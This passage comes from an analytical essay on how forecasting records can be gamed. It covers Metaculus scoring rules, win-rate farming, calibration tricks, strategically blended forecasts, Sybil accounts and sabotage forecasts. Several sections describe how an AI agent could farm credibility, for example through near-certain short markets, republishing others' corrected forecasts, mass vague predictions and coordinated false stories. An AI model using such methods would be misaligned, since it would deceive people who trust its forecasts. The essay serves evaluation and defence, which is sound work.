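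Metaculus ran into both problems when it designed its current leaderboards. It first tried ranking people by average peer score, but the "winners" had answered fewer than five questions and been very lucky. It then required at least 30 questions, but the top places went to people who had answered between 30 and 40, and changing the threshold shifted the winners to just above the new one. Since 2024, it has divided the sum of a forecaster's peer scores by the forecaster's total coverage. A forecast that stands for a question's whole life adds 1 to coverage, and one that stands for half of it adds 0.5. Any total below 30 counts as 30, which in effect pads short records with zeros. Someone who averages +40 on five fully covered questions gets 200/30 = 6.7, while someone who averages +20 on thirty gets 600/30 = 20.

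This rule divides a forecaster's total score by 30 until she reaches a coverage of 30, so until then any question on which she expects a positive score helps her. After that, a forecaster averaging +20 would lower her rank by answering a question on which she expects +10. Metaculus acknowledged in the essay that ranking by averages could discourage strategic users from answering some questions.

Since March 2024, Metaculus has ranked tournament entrants by the sum of their peer scores. Each prize is proportional to the square of that sum, so an entrant with twice another's total wins four times as much money, which makes skipping questions expensive.

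Metaculus also awards medals for the sum of "baseline" scores, which compare a forecaster with chance instead of with other people. On a yes-or-no question, the baseline score is 100 × (1 + log₂ p), where p is the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, so a 50% forecast scores 0 and a perfect forecast scores 100. The table shows Clara's and Dan's expected scores per question under each rule, assuming everyone else forecasts 98% on her questions and 60% on his.

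| Score | Clara (98% questions) | Dan (70% questions) | Who leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier (lower is better) | 0.0196 | 0.21 | Clara |
| Relative Brier (lower is better) | 0 | −0.01 | Dan |
| Baseline (higher is better) | +85.9 | +11.9 | Clara |
| Peer (higher is better) | 0 | +2.2 | Dan |

Clara could earn her 85.9 points by copying. A hundred such answers would earn her as many baseline points as Dan could expect from about 720 of his. Metaculus says its baseline leaderboard recognises people who forecast on many questions, which is reasonable for a forecasting site to encourage. But a reader who took a baseline medal as proof of unusual insight could be badly wrong.

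### Winning 99% of the time

On prediction markets, the figure most like Clara's Brier score is the win rate, the share of markets in which a trader made money. MEXC's *Why a 99% Win Rate on Polymarket trackers is a trap* (2026) describes a trading account, or wallet, that won in 99% of 1,400 markets but made only $8,200. MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, reposted the article, which promotes another company's way of ranking traders, so the wallet works better as an illustration than as evidence, although the arithmetic is easy to check.

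Suppose a wallet buys 100 contracts at 99 cents apiece in each of 1,400 markets. Each contract pays $1 if it wins, and the wallet wins in 99% of the markets. It gains $1 in each of 1,386 markets and loses $99 in each of the other 14. Its gains and losses both total $1,386, so it makes no profit despite its 99% win rate. A trader who wins only 67% of the time but pays 60 cents per contract makes nearly 12 cents on every dollar spent.

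Trade data show a similar pattern. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) analysed 588 million trades by 2.48 million wallets on Polymarket, a large prediction market, between November 2022 and March 2026. Contracts bought at 90 cents or more would have earned 0.83 cents per dollar before fees if held to the end (95% interval 0.60 to 1.07). A trader who bought only such contracts would usually win but make very little each time.

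They then looked at habitual buyers of favourites. Each month they picked the tenth of wallets that had bought the most contracts at 90 cents or more over the previous six months, relative to what the rest of their trading would predict. In the following month, these wallets accounted for 15.1% of the money spent on such contracts but only 4.8% of the net gain. They earned 0.25 cents per dollar, compared with 0.88 cents for other buyers, so a habit of buying near-certainties was not a sign of skill.

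The habitual buyers may not have been farming a reputation. The study didn't measure win rates or motives, and it couldn't tell which wallets belonged to bots. Contracts priced at 90 cents or more attracted 43% of all the money spent in markets that had ended, so buying them is ordinary.

An AI agent could quickly build a high win rate in very short markets. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) examined Polymarket contracts on whether Bitcoin's price would rise or fall over five minutes. In rounds without signs of manipulation, a side priced at 90 cents or more with a minute to go won 98.2% of the time. An agent that bought only those sides could collect hundreds of wins without predicting anything the price didn't already show. If it paid 98 cents a share, it would roughly break even.

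One event can also supply many wins. Polymarket may split an election with ten candidates into ten yes-or-no markets. A trader who buys "no" on nine of them is right at least eight times. In Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe's data, one event contained 144 markets.

### A tournament with a common list of questions

The simplest way to stop people from choosing their questions is to give everyone the same list. In spring 2026 Metaculus ran a tournament in which 173 bots competed on 297 scored questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions, and Metaculus hid their forecasts so that the bots couldn't copy them. It ranked the bots by the sum of their "spot" peer scores, which count only the forecast in place at a set time.

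These rules close most of the routes described above. A bot gains nothing by skipping questions or waiting for late news, and very little from questions that every other bot finds easy. Two bots with average scores high enough for the top five finished 41st and 21st, having answered only 51 and 137 questions. The winner, GreeneiBot2, had answered 288. Metaculus said the two bots might just have been lucky, although they might also have been very good, and the ranking gave them no way to show it.

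To compare bots with professionals, Metaculus picked the ten best bots by their results on questions the professionals hadn't answered, then combined those bots' forecasts and scored them on the 99 questions both groups had answered. If it had used the same questions for both steps, the luck that helped a bot get picked would also have raised the bots' combined score.

The bot team scored −1.25 against the professionals, with a 95% interval from −4.87 to 2.37. A negative score means the professionals were more accurate, but the interval includes zero, so the difference wasn't statistically significant. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots had scored −20.03. Individually, nine of the ten professionals still beat every bot. The best bots had earned their records under rules that gave almost no credit for easy questions, so a long and successful forecasting record from an AI agent isn't suspicious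 in itself.

Even when all forecasters answer the same questions, someone has to decide how much each question should count. In 2024 Metaculus asked whether each of 15 countries would confirm cases of a strain of mpox. The answers depended largely on whether the disease spread, so a forecaster with one correct hunch could look right 15 times. Metaculus proposed giving each question in a group of N logically related ones a weight of log₂(N + 1)/(N + 1), so that 15 related questions would together count as 3.75 questions. When it applied a set of such weights to that summer's bot tournament, one bot fell from 18th to 36th.

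Small differences between lists of questions can matter just as much. Another bot in the same tournament ranked 40th among the bots but first when Metaculus compared each bot with the professionals. One reason was a question about a music award, on which the bot gave a 1% chance to something that happened and scored −383. That question didn't count in the second ranking because the professionals hadn't answered it. Metaculus attributed most such differences to noise.

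### Adjusting for difficulty, and what it costs

Requiring forecasters to answer every question on a list would drive some of them away and encourage others to guess or copy. A specialist in Sudanese politics may have nothing useful to add about Tesla, and a busy person may not have time for 297 questions.

Sempere and Lawsen suggested treating a forecaster as having entered the community median on every question she skipped. A US research programme had already used a limited version of this, giving anyone who joined a question late her group's median score for the days she had missed (*Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events*, 2024). Under the full version, skipping hard questions would no longer help. But an account that had never made a forecast would display the crowd's score, which is better than most people's, so the site would also have to show how many forecasts the account had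 made itself. Sempere and Lawsen also noted that this method doesn't reward those who forecast first, when there is little to copy.

Other methods let people choose their questions and correct the scores afterward. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) subtracts the crowd median's Brier score on the same question and, when it compares forecasters over a season, leaves out those who made too few forecasts. ForecastBench, a public test of forecasting by AI systems, goes a step further. As *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes it, the organisers estimate how hard each question was, partly from how all the systems did on it, then subtract that estimate from each system's Brier score and add back the average difficulty. Since March 2026 the official leaderboard has turned the result into an index:

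100 × (1 − √(average adjusted Brier score))

Suppose such a site had equal numbers of Clara's and Dan's questions, and used the crowd's scores of 0.0196 and 0.22 as the difficulties. The average difficulty would be 0.12. Clara's adjusted score would be 0.12 and Dan's 0.11, so her index would be about 65 and his about 67.

Adjusting for a question's difficulty by comparing forecasters with one another is unreliable when the other forecasters are few or careless. An easy question can then look hard, which makes any competent forecaster look gifted. Prophet Arena instead compares each forecast with the market price at the time, which also accounts for a question getting easier as its end approaches. This works only for questions that people are trading on.

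A harsher remedy would be to ignore any question on which the crowd is nearly certain. This would stop Clara, but it would also discard evidence about who can predict rare events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) considers 50 questions with a 50% base rate and 50 about rare events with a 5% base rate. A forecaster who knows only the base rates has an average Brier score of about 0.149. One who predicts every rare event perfectly, but knows nothing about the rest, averages 0.125. Someone could do equally well by giving every rare event a 5% chance and sorting the other questions into those with a 72% chance and those with a 28% chance. If the rare events were bank failures or coups, most readers would much rather hear from the forecaster who predicted them all, even though her Brier score is no better.

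*Pitfalls* recommends reporting at least the Brier score, calibration and the logarithmic score together. Metaculus prefers the logarithmic score because it is much more sensitive to extreme probabilities. A forecaster who gives an event 90% when everyone else gives it 5% gets a peer score of +289 if it happens. A forecaster who says 98% along with everyone else gets zero.

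## Hedged predictions and calibration without knowledge

Forecasters who must answer a fixed list of questions can't choose easy ones, but they can still give the same answer to everything. In Metaculus's tournament for bots in the second quarter of 2025, 80% of the yes-or-no questions resolved "no". A forecaster who gave each of them a 20% chance of "yes" would have been perfectly calibrated without helping anyone decide which events to prepare for.

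She would have had to guess the rate in advance, but that isn't hard. Metaculus says that 70% of the questions on its main feed resolve "no". If she had used that figure to forecast 30% on every question, her Brier score would have been 0.17 instead of 0.16.

Starting from a base rate is good practice. The bot that won the tournament wrote one report on how often similar events had happened and another on the particular case. The 20% forecaster uses the base rate but doesn't examine the particular case.

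### Splitting the Brier score

Emma and Finn each forecast 100 events, 20 of which happen, and both are perfectly calibrated. Emma says 20% every time. Finn says 60% for 20 of the events, of which 12 happen, and 10% for the other 80, of which 8 happen.

The difference between them lies in the discrimination part of the Brier score. To compute each part, group a person's forecasts by the probability stated. Let a group contain n of the N forecasts, all of them saying f, and let o be the share of that group's events that happened. Let ō be the share of all N events that happened. Then, adding up over groups,

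miscalibration = Σ (n/N)(f − o)²

discrimination = Σ (n/N)(o − ō)²

uncertainty = ō(1 − ō)

As before, the Brier score is miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty.

Every forecast in a group is the same number, so the group's average squared error is the squared gap between that number and how often the event happened in that group, plus the variance of the outcomes within the group. Averaged over groups, the first term is miscalibration and the second is what Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, call refinement. The variance of all the outcomes (uncertainty) equals the variance within groups (refinement) plus the variance between them (discrimination), so refinement is uncertainty minus discrimination.

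The table adds Gwen, who sorts the questions exactly as Finn does but says 90% where he says 60%.

| Forecaster | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emma (always 20%) | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Finn (60% or 10%) | 0 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Gwen (90% or 10%) | 0.018 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.138 |

A website that displayed only calibration would rank Emma above Gwen, although Gwen is much more useful. Gwen's readers can learn that when she says 90%, the event happens 60% of the time. Foster and Hart prove that this correction works even while the record is still growing. If readers replace each of her forecasts with the frequency at which her earlier forecasts of the same value came true, the score improves in the long run by at least her miscalibration. Nobody can improve Emma's forecasts this way, because they don't distinguish one question from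 another.

An agent could also farm credibility by applying the correction to Gwen's forecasts and republishing them. It could eventually have a better Brier score than hers while knowing nothing except her record.

### Calibration scores reward saying less

Some calibration measures penalise people for making informative forecasts. In *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025) replace every forecast in a list with the list's average. Under all previously known measures, this never raises the calibration error, whatever the outcomes, and often lowers it.

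In their example, each event has a different true probability, somewhere between one third and two thirds. A forecaster who knows and reports every probability puts each event in a group of its own, where the observed frequency is either 0% or 100%. Her expected calibration error, a common measure, is therefore at least 33 percentage points. If she said 50% every time instead, her error would shrink towards zero as the record grew. Sorting the forecasts into wider bins reduces the problem but doesn't remove the advantage of the constant answer.

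Their replacement splits the forecasts at a random threshold. For each group, it squares the difference between the number of events predicted and the number that happened. The final error is the sum of the two squares, averaged over all thresholds and divided by the square of the number of questions. Honest forecasts minimise its expected value. On 100 questions drawn at random from a pool like Emma and Finn's, her expected error would be 0.0016 and his 0.0012. Finn does better, so the measure removes the reward for hiding knowledge. But it rewards knowledge only slightly, because both errors approach zero on a long record, as they should for a measure of calibration.

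*Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025) shows that U-calibration, another calibration measure, gives forecasters a reason to exaggerate their uncertainty. It also describes an incentive, which earlier work found in other measures, to cancel out past errors by deliberately misforecasting future events.

### Passing the test without knowing anything

Emma needed a stable base rate that she could guess. In 1998 Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster can do without one. If she is allowed to randomise, she can guarantee that her forecasts will be close to calibrated in the long run on any sequence of outcomes. Hart (2022) recalls in *Calibrated Forecasts* that Foster and Vohra circulated the result in 1991 and that several journals rejected it because it "cannot be true".

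In the theorem's setup, a forecaster states the chance of rain each day and an opponent controls the weather. The opponent knows her method and everything that has happened so far, but not the random draw she uses to choose today's forecast. Without that draw, the opponent could make it rain exactly when her forecast was below 50%, and her forecasts would be badly calibrated.

Foster and Hart (2022), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, give a simple method for making calibrated rain forecasts. For each forecast she might use, the forecaster tallies how many more of the days with that forecast were rainy than it implied. Suppose she has forecast 40% ten times and it rained on six of those days, so the tally is 6 − 4 = +2. She has also forecast 50% ten times and it rained on four of those days, so that tally is 4 − 5 = −1. Today she forecasts 40% with probability one third and 50% with probability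 two thirds.

If it rains, a forecast of 40% makes the first tally worse, but a forecast of 50% makes the second one better. If it stays dry, the effects reverse. She chose the odds in inverse proportion to the tallies, so the expected harm and benefit nearly cancel whether or not it rains. The small difference that remains comes from the ten-point gap between the two forecasts, and a finer scale reduces it.

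The tally for 0% can't be negative, and the tally for 100% can't be positive. So somewhere in that range, either a tally is exactly zero, in which case she uses that forecast, or a positive tally sits next to a negative one, which gives her a suitable pair. She never thinks about the weather. Foster and Hart call this "backcasting" because she is only repairing her past record.

Hart's own proof treats the problem as a game between the forecaster and an opponent who decides whether it rains. If the forecaster knew the opponent's strategy, she could be calibrated by working out the true chance of rain each day and announcing it, so she has a good reply to every strategy. In a finite game where players can randomise, John von Neumann's minimax theorem then guarantees that she has a single strategy that does well against all of them. Hart shows that N³ forecasts are enough for an expected calibration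 error of at most 1/N. For example, 1,000 forecasts are enough to keep the expected error to 10 percentage points, and 8,000 are enough for 5 points.

### Cleverer tests

Replacing calibration with another test probably won't screen out forecasters who know nothing. *A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories* (Sandroni and Shmaya, 2013) recounts two results about tests that use only the forecasts someone made and the outcomes that followed. If such a test is likely to pass an expert who knows the true probabilities, whatever process produces the data, then a forecaster who knows nothing can also be likely to pass it. Sandroni proved this in 2003 for a limited number of observations, and Shmaya extended it in 2008 to an unlimited number.

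The argument for limited data again uses the minimax theorem. For every process, a forecaster who knows that process would pass the test. The theorem then implies that a forecaster can pass whatever the process is, using a single way of randomising forecasts.

These theorems make the strong assumptions that the tester has not ruled out any process that could generate the data, and that the forecaster knows the test. The theorems also show only that a winning strategy exists. A few lines of code can implement one for calibration, but the strategy for some other test might be too hard to compute. *A Nonmanipulable Test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) cites a test by Fortnow and Vohra that takes a great deal of computation to cheat.

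### Ways out, and what they assume

Olszewski and Sandroni get around the theorems by requiring the expert to state, before any data arrive, the probability of the next outcome after every possible history. Two weeks of daily rain forecasts would require 16,383 probabilities, only 14 of which would be for histories that actually occur. A program could supply them all if its forecasts depended only on past outcomes, but the forecasts of a bot that reads the news also depend on what it reads.

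Olszewski and Sandroni's test starts from a list of outcome sequences that comes arbitrarily close to every possible sequence. Around each one it draws a neighbourhood so small that, under the expert's own theory, the outcomes have almost no chance of landing in any of them. It rejects the theory if the outcomes keep landing in these neighbourhoods however small it makes them. The true theory passes with probability one. Someone who picks a theory at random will fail on a set of sequences that is large in the topological sense, but such a set can still be very improbable. Olszewski and Sandroni explicitly don't claim that an ignorant expert is likely to fail.

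Another approach rules out some processes. Sandroni and Shmaya assume that the order of the outcomes carries no information, as with repeated tosses of a coin whose bias is unknown. For this case they construct a test that an ignorant forecaster can't be sure of passing, but it requires an infinite record. With any finite number of tosses the impossibility result applies again, even though enough tosses would let the tester estimate the coin's bias as precisely as she liked. The assumption also fits few of the questions people care about, since events such as elections and wars aren't interchangeable.

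Comparing two experts is more promising. *Screening of Informed and Uninformed Experts* (Barreras and Riascos, 2016) reports a result by Al-Najjar and Weinstein that if one of the two is known to be informed, comparing their forecasts will probably identify which. If neither is informed, both can pass.

Barreras and Riascos propose a contract that pays each of two experts according to how much better his Brier score is than the other's, plus a small fixed fee. Suppose an event's true probability is either 20% or 80%, and the contract pays $100 times the difference in scores plus $5. An expert who knows the true probability expects at least $5. An ignorant expert can limit his losses by saying 50%, but against an informed rival he expects to lose $9, which the fee reduces to $4. He will turn the contract down if he judges it by the worst case and thinks his rival might be informed. But two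 ignorant experts who agree to give identical forecasts collect $5 each, and one operator with two accounts would collect $5 on each.

A contract can also screen out charlatans when there is only one expert, if expertise means the ability to learn. Whitmeyer and Zhang (2026), in *Testing Experts Who Can Learn*, prove that when experts can't learn, any contract that every expert would accept also attracts every charlatan. When experts can learn, their contract pays the expert to name the outcome he thinks least likely and charges him a penalty if it happens.

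In one of their examples, one of two possible outcomes has a 75% chance, but nobody knows which. A pilot study points to the likelier outcome 75% of the time. Suppose a forecaster receives a $450 fee for naming an outcome and pays a $1,000 penalty if that outcome happens, and the study costs $50. A charlatan who has no idea which outcome is likelier expects to pay the penalty half the time, for an average loss of $50. An expert who starts out equally unsure runs the study and names the outcome it points away from. That outcome happens 37.5% of the time, so he expects to gain $450 − $375 − $50 = $25.

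The contract deters charlatans who have doubts. But one who is convinced that an outcome has only a 30% chance expects to make $150, so he signs. Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that no contract can deter every charlatan. They also assume that the charlatan pays the penalty, but the operator of an AI agent might abandon the account instead.

### Steering a decision with a clean record

The forecasters discussed so far did not know the true probabilities. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2026) examines how far an expert who does know them can misreport them without being caught. In its example, tomorrow's weather is the same as today's 80% of the time, so the true chance of rain is 80% after a wet day and 20% after a dry one. The paper compares three sets of forecasts over the same ten days, five of them rainy. The Brier scores in the table are calculated from the paper's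 data.

| Forecasts | Rain after the higher forecast | Rain after the lower forecast | Passes calibration test? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful (80% or 20%) | 4 days of 5 | 1 day of 5 | Yes | 0.16 |
| Coarse (60% or 40%) | 3 days of 5 | 2 days of 5 | Yes | 0.24 |
| Extreme (100% or 0%) | 4 days of 5 | 1 day of 5 | No | 0.20 |

The coarse forecaster passes the calibration test because she mixes the two kinds of day in the right proportions. Over a long period she would say 60% on two thirds of the days when the true chance was 80% and on one third of the days when it was 20%. The average chance of rain on the days she says 60% is therefore 60%, and the test checks only that average. The extreme forecaster separates the days as well as the truthful one, but he fails the test because he overstates his confidence. He still gets a better Brier score than the coarse forecaster.

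Jain and Perchet prove that, for processes whose statistical pattern is stable over time, an expert can stay calibrated in the long run only by blending true probabilities in this way. She can therefore withhold as much of her knowledge as she likes, but she can't exaggerate it and remain calibrated.

That is enough to steer a decision. Suppose an analyst knows each day whether an asset has an 80% or a 20% chance of rising, and each applies on half of all days. An investor makes $2 if he buys and the asset rises, and loses $3 if he buys and it doesn't, so he buys whenever the forecast is at least 60%. The analyst earns $1 each time the investor buys. If she is truthful, he buys on 50 days out of 100 and makes 40 × $2 − 10 × $3 = $50.

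Now she says 60% on all the good days and on half of the bad ones. He buys on 75 days and the asset rises on 45 of them, so his profit falls to 45 × $2 − 30 × $3 = $0, while her commission goes up by half. Her calibration is still perfect, because the asset rises on exactly 60% of the days when she says 60% and on 20% of the days when she says 20%.

In the general version, the investor trusts the analyst's forecasts as long as the analyst keeps passing the calibration test, and the analyst faces a large penalty for failing. The analyst's best long-run payoff then equals what she could earn by publicly committing in advance to a rule for what to reveal. An ignorant forecaster can also stay calibrated, but she generally has less to gain from it because she doesn't know which days to combine under a single forecast.

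An investor who learned from experience instead of testing calibration could be tricked in a different way. Jain and Perchet consider someone who, after each forecast, tends to choose the action that has had the best payoff following that forecast in the past. The expert is truthful for the first half of the period and then swaps her high and low forecasts. The investor is slow to adjust because he has a long record of what followed each forecast. In their example, the expert's average payoff rises from 2 to about 2.5. A running calibration check would catch her fairly soon, since events she called 20% likely would start happening 80% of the time.

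### Predictions nobody can score

A single dry day can't prove a 70% forecast of rain wrong, but the outcomes of a hundred such forecasts can prove them wrong as a group. Predictions made in words often can't be proved wrong even in large numbers. They lose information in the same way as the coarse rain forecasts, and usually more of it.

If a commentator says "there is a real chance of unrest" whenever he puts the probability between 20% and 70%, readers can't tell which events he thought more likely. Leaving out the date makes a prediction safer still. An event with a 5% chance each year has a 40% chance of happening within ten years and a 92% chance within fifty. Someone who says only that it "will happen" can wait to be right, and nobody can ever mark him wrong. Vague conditions also protect a forecaster. If he warns that prices will surge "unless the government acts" and they don't,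 he can usually find something the government did. Readers can check whether a condition was met if it names the act and the deadline.

Emma had to commit to her groups before she knew the outcomes, but a forecaster who makes vague predictions can sort them afterwards. If he says that each of Emma's 100 events "could well happen" and 20 of them do, he can present those as successes and point out that he never said the other 80 were likely. A generous reader who thought he meant 90% for the 20 and 10% for the 80 would give him a Brier score of 0.01, far better than Finn's. But he said the same thing about all 100 events, so his discrimination is zero. An AI agent could post thousands of such predictions with little effort and later quote the ones that came true.

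Many people who use vague words are unsure rather than evasive. Forecasting sites avoid vagueness by requiring a number, a date and a rule for deciding the outcome. Anyone scoring ordinary commentary has to supply these for the author, so the score depends heavily on how charitably they interpret it.

### Finite records and proper scores

The Foster–Vohra strategy is less of a practical threat than Emma, who needs only a decent guess at the base rate. The 2025 bot tournament had about 200 yes-or-no questions, and for 216 forecasts Hart's bound guarantees only that the average calibration error is no more than 17 points, which is too weak to be impressive. The strategy also has to see each outcome before making the next forecast, whereas the tournament opened a new question every two hours and many outcomes came much later. The guarantee covers the worst case, though, and a randomising forecaster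 might do better on ordinary events that nobody has arranged to defeat her.

Neither method produces discrimination. Foster and Hart therefore conclude that a tester should judge experts by the Brier score and not by calibration alone.

This doesn't contradict Sandroni's theorem, which covers only tests that a truthful expert would almost always pass. A rule such as "pass anyone with a Brier score below 0.2" isn't one of them, because even a perfect forecaster scores 0.25 on tosses of a fair coin. A tester who uses a fixed threshold will therefore reject some real experts who took on hard questions. Comparing people on the same questions avoids this problem and can be done with a finite record. Finn's average advantage over Emma is 0.04 per question, which would reach twice its standard error after about 93 independent questions.

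The choice of proper scoring rule matters less for Emma than for people who know something. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) shows that every proper rule splits into a calibration part and a refinement part, and that if a forecaster's miscalibration disappears under the Brier score, it disappears under every bounded proper rule. (The logarithmic score isn't bounded, since a forecast of 0% for something that happens earns an infinite penalty.) No proper rule would put Emma ahead of Finn, because his groups are subdivisions of hers. But when two calibrated forecasters know different things, their ranking can depend on the rule. Foster and Hart construct a pair in which one does at least as well as the other under the Brier score and worse under another standard rule.

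A proper score doesn't show how much a forecaster withheld. The analyst who steered the investor has a Brier score of 0.22, against 0.25 for someone who always says 50%, so she looks like an honest forecaster with modest skill. Only a rival who did better on the same days would show that 0.16 was possible. Paying her for accuracy would help if the payment were large enough. Her blended forecasts add 6 points to her total Brier score over 100 days and earn her $25 in extra commission, so she would earn more by telling the truth only if she lost more than about $4.17 per point.

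## Coordinated predictions from many accounts

Comparing forecasters on the same questions stops a single account from getting ahead by choosing easy questions or repeating the base rate. But this safeguard depends on the accounts belonging to different people. An operator with many Sybil accounts needs only one good record, and can let the other accounts do badly to get it.

### Keeping the lucky account

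Suppose a forecasting site asks ten yes-or-no questions. An operator opens 1,024 accounts and gives each a different combination of answers, covering all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possibilities. One account will get all ten right, and the site's timestamps will show that it made every prediction before the event.

The scheme is a version of an old stock-tip fraud. A swindler writes to 1,024 people, telling half of them that a share will rise this week and the other half that it will fall. The next week he writes only to the 512 who received the correct prediction, and splits them in the same way. After ten weeks one person has received ten correct predictions and may be willing to pay for an eleventh. That person never sees the wrong predictions sent to the others. On a forecasting site the wrong predictions may stay public, but a reader who doesn't know that the accounts are connected has no reason to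 look for them.

If each question ends before the next one opens, the operator can abandon an account after its first mistake. He then makes 1,024 predictions on the first question, 512 on the second and so on, for a total of only 2,046 over ten questions. Longer perfect records quickly become impractical because each extra question doubles the number of accounts he needs. Twenty questions would take more than a million accounts. An owner with 88 accounts, the average on Moltbook, could guarantee a perfect record on six questions.

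Some accounts will build strong but imperfect records even if they don't coordinate their guesses. If 1,000 accounts guess at random on 20 questions with even odds, each has a 2.07% chance of getting at least 15 right, so about 21 of them will. The best will probably get 17 or more. Luck matters less over longer records. On 200 such questions, the best of the 1,000 accounts would get only about 61% right.

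Proper scoring rules don't prevent this, because they give an account its best expected score for reporting honest probabilities, while the operator cares only about the best score among all the accounts. On an even-odds question, an account that answers 0% or 100% has an expected Brier score of 0.5, twice as bad as the 0.25 it would get by answering 50%. But an account that guesses right every time gets a perfect score of zero.

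### Why the number of accounts matters

Suppose that one forecaster in 100 is an expert who gets 80% of such questions right, and that the rest are guessing. An expert has a 10.7% chance (0.8¹⁰) of getting ten out of ten, and a guesser has a chance of about 0.1% (1/1,024). A given expert is therefore 110 times as likely as a given guesser to have a perfect record. A reader who sees a perfect record should raise her estimate that its owner is an expert from 1% to about 53%.

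Now suppose she learns that the owner had 1,024 accounts and covered every combination. He would have had a perfect record to show her whether or not he knew anything, so her estimate should go back to 1%. Far fewer accounts would do most of the damage. The chance that at least one of N random guessers gets all ten right is

1 − (1 − 1/1,024)ᴺ

which is about 9% for 100 accounts. That is nearly as high as the chance that an expert with a single account gets ten out of ten, so the perfect record is hardly evidence of expertise at all.

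Open contests also select lucky records, without any deception. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* analyzes the 2026 tournament, which had 173 bots. The top ten had average scores between 13.2 and 18.9, but a typical 95% interval was about 8.5 points wide, and Metaculus concluded that no bot was clearly ahead. It also warned that comparing more individuals makes it more likely that luck will put one of them in the wrong place. Tests that separate skill from luck can adjust for the 173 entrants because that number is public, but they can't adjust for accounts that nobody has connected.

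### Making the competition worse

Relative scores give an operator another use for spare accounts. Clara, who answers only questions on which everyone says 98%, has a peer score of zero. Suppose that she and four other people have answered one of these questions, and that she opens a second account and uses it to say 1%. If the event happens, her main account's score is now

100 × (ln 0.98 − ln 0.01)/5 = +92

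because one of the five forecasts in her comparison group was terrible. If the event doesn't happen, the second account looks brilliant and her main account scores −78. Since the event has a 98% chance, she expects to gain 88 points. The peer score was supposed to make easy questions worthless, and her second account makes them valuable again.

The gain shrinks as more people answer. With 99 honest rivals instead of four, the same bad forecast would add less than 5 points. Sempere and Lawsen also noted that the bad forecasts raise the score of everyone else who answered the question. Clara therefore benefits most from questions that few of her rivals have answered.

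When everyone answers the same questions, a bad forecast raises all the honest entrants' scores by similar amounts, so it has little effect on their ranking. It could still affect the prize money, because Metaculus bases each entrant's share on the square of their total peer score and pays nothing for negative totals. Suppose four entrants are heading for totals of +30, +10, −10 and −30. The leader would get 90% of the money and the runner-up, Hugo, 10%.

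On one question all four give an event a 60% chance, and Hugo uses a second account to forecast 8%. If the event happens, each of the four totals rises by about 50, to +80, +60, +40 and +20, and Hugo's share triples to 30%. If it doesn't happen, his total falls below zero and he gets nothing. His expected share is 18%, still well above his original 10%. In a tournament with a hundred entrants, one bad forecast would make little difference.

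Metaculus limits the damage by restricting forecasts on yes-or-no questions to between 0.1% and 99.9%, so the scores of two forecasts can't differ by more than 691 points. Its older relative score compared each forecaster with the median of everyone else. Clara's second account would have gained her nothing under that rule, because the median of the other five forecasts would still have been 98%. The newer peer score is easier to sabotage in this way because it uses an average, which a single extreme forecast can move.

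Metaculus also lets each person enter a competition only once, and forbids using multiple email addresses, identities or devices to get around this. Anyone who enters twice forfeits all their entries. Winners may have to prove their identity, but sabotage accounts never win, so this check wouldn't directly expose them.

In 2024 Metaculus allowed "Only 1 bot per person or team". Its page for the spring 2026 tournament, *AI Forecasting Benchmark Series*, allows "One prize-eligible bot per user" and requires bot makers to let staff inspect their code. The new wording seems to leave room for extra bots that can't win prizes, although their forecasts would still affect everyone's peer scores. Two bots called Preseen-Atlas and Preseen-Chestnut finished second and fifth that spring. If one team made both, as the names suggest, it did so openly, and bots that forecast this well were not sabotaging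 the tournament.

An operator could also mislead rival forecasters to lower their scores. Sempere and Lawsen point out that contests that score forecasters on their accuracy relative to each other give them a reason to withhold information or spread false information. They mention a 2017 poll by an obscure group, Delphi Analytica, that showed the musician Kid Rock ahead of Senator Debbie Stabenow in Michigan. On PredictIt, a prediction market, a contract on her re-election fell from 78 cents to as low as 63 the day after the poll came out, and finished at 70. The group denied trying to move the market. In 2021 Sempere and Lawsen didn't consider misleading information an urgent problem, partly because forecasting contests were small. AI agents could make a false story look better supported by repeating it from many accounts.

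### Prizes for coming first

A prize for first place encourages exaggeration even when everyone has only one account, as with the forecaster who believes 80% but says 95% to beat a rival at 90%. *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007) showed that someone who wants to beat another forecaster should usually report a probability closer to 0% or 100% than the one she believes. As a result, well-calibrated people can look overconfident. Their forecasts will mislead readers who take them at face value, but someone who knows how strongly they were competing can correct for the exaggeration.

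A forecaster with two accounts can be certain that one of them will beat a rival, even if she has no opinion about the event. If the rival says 90%, she says 95% on one account and 85% on the other. The first account beats the rival if the event happens, and the second does if it doesn't.

*Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which three people forecast an event whose true probability is 50%. Alice says 50%, Bob says 90% and Charlie says 10%. Alice is the best forecaster, but she can't win, because Bob beats her if the event happens and Charlie beats her if it doesn't. If one operator controls both Bob's and Charlie's accounts, one of them always beats Alice.

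Asking more questions doesn't help Alice much. Suppose ten independent events each have even odds. Alice says 50% each time and gets a Brier score of 0.25. On each question, one of the operator's accounts gives 60% to a random side and the other gives 60% to the opposite side. An account with six correct picks scores 0.24, which beats Alice. One of the two accounts will get at least six right unless they tie at five each, and a tie happens about 25% of the time. So an operator who knows nothing about the events beats a perfect forecaster about three times out of four.

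The 2017 Kaggle basketball contest let each participant submit two sets of predictions, so anyone could have openly used a milder version of this strategy. An operator with hidden accounts could submit many more.

### Choosing the winner by lottery

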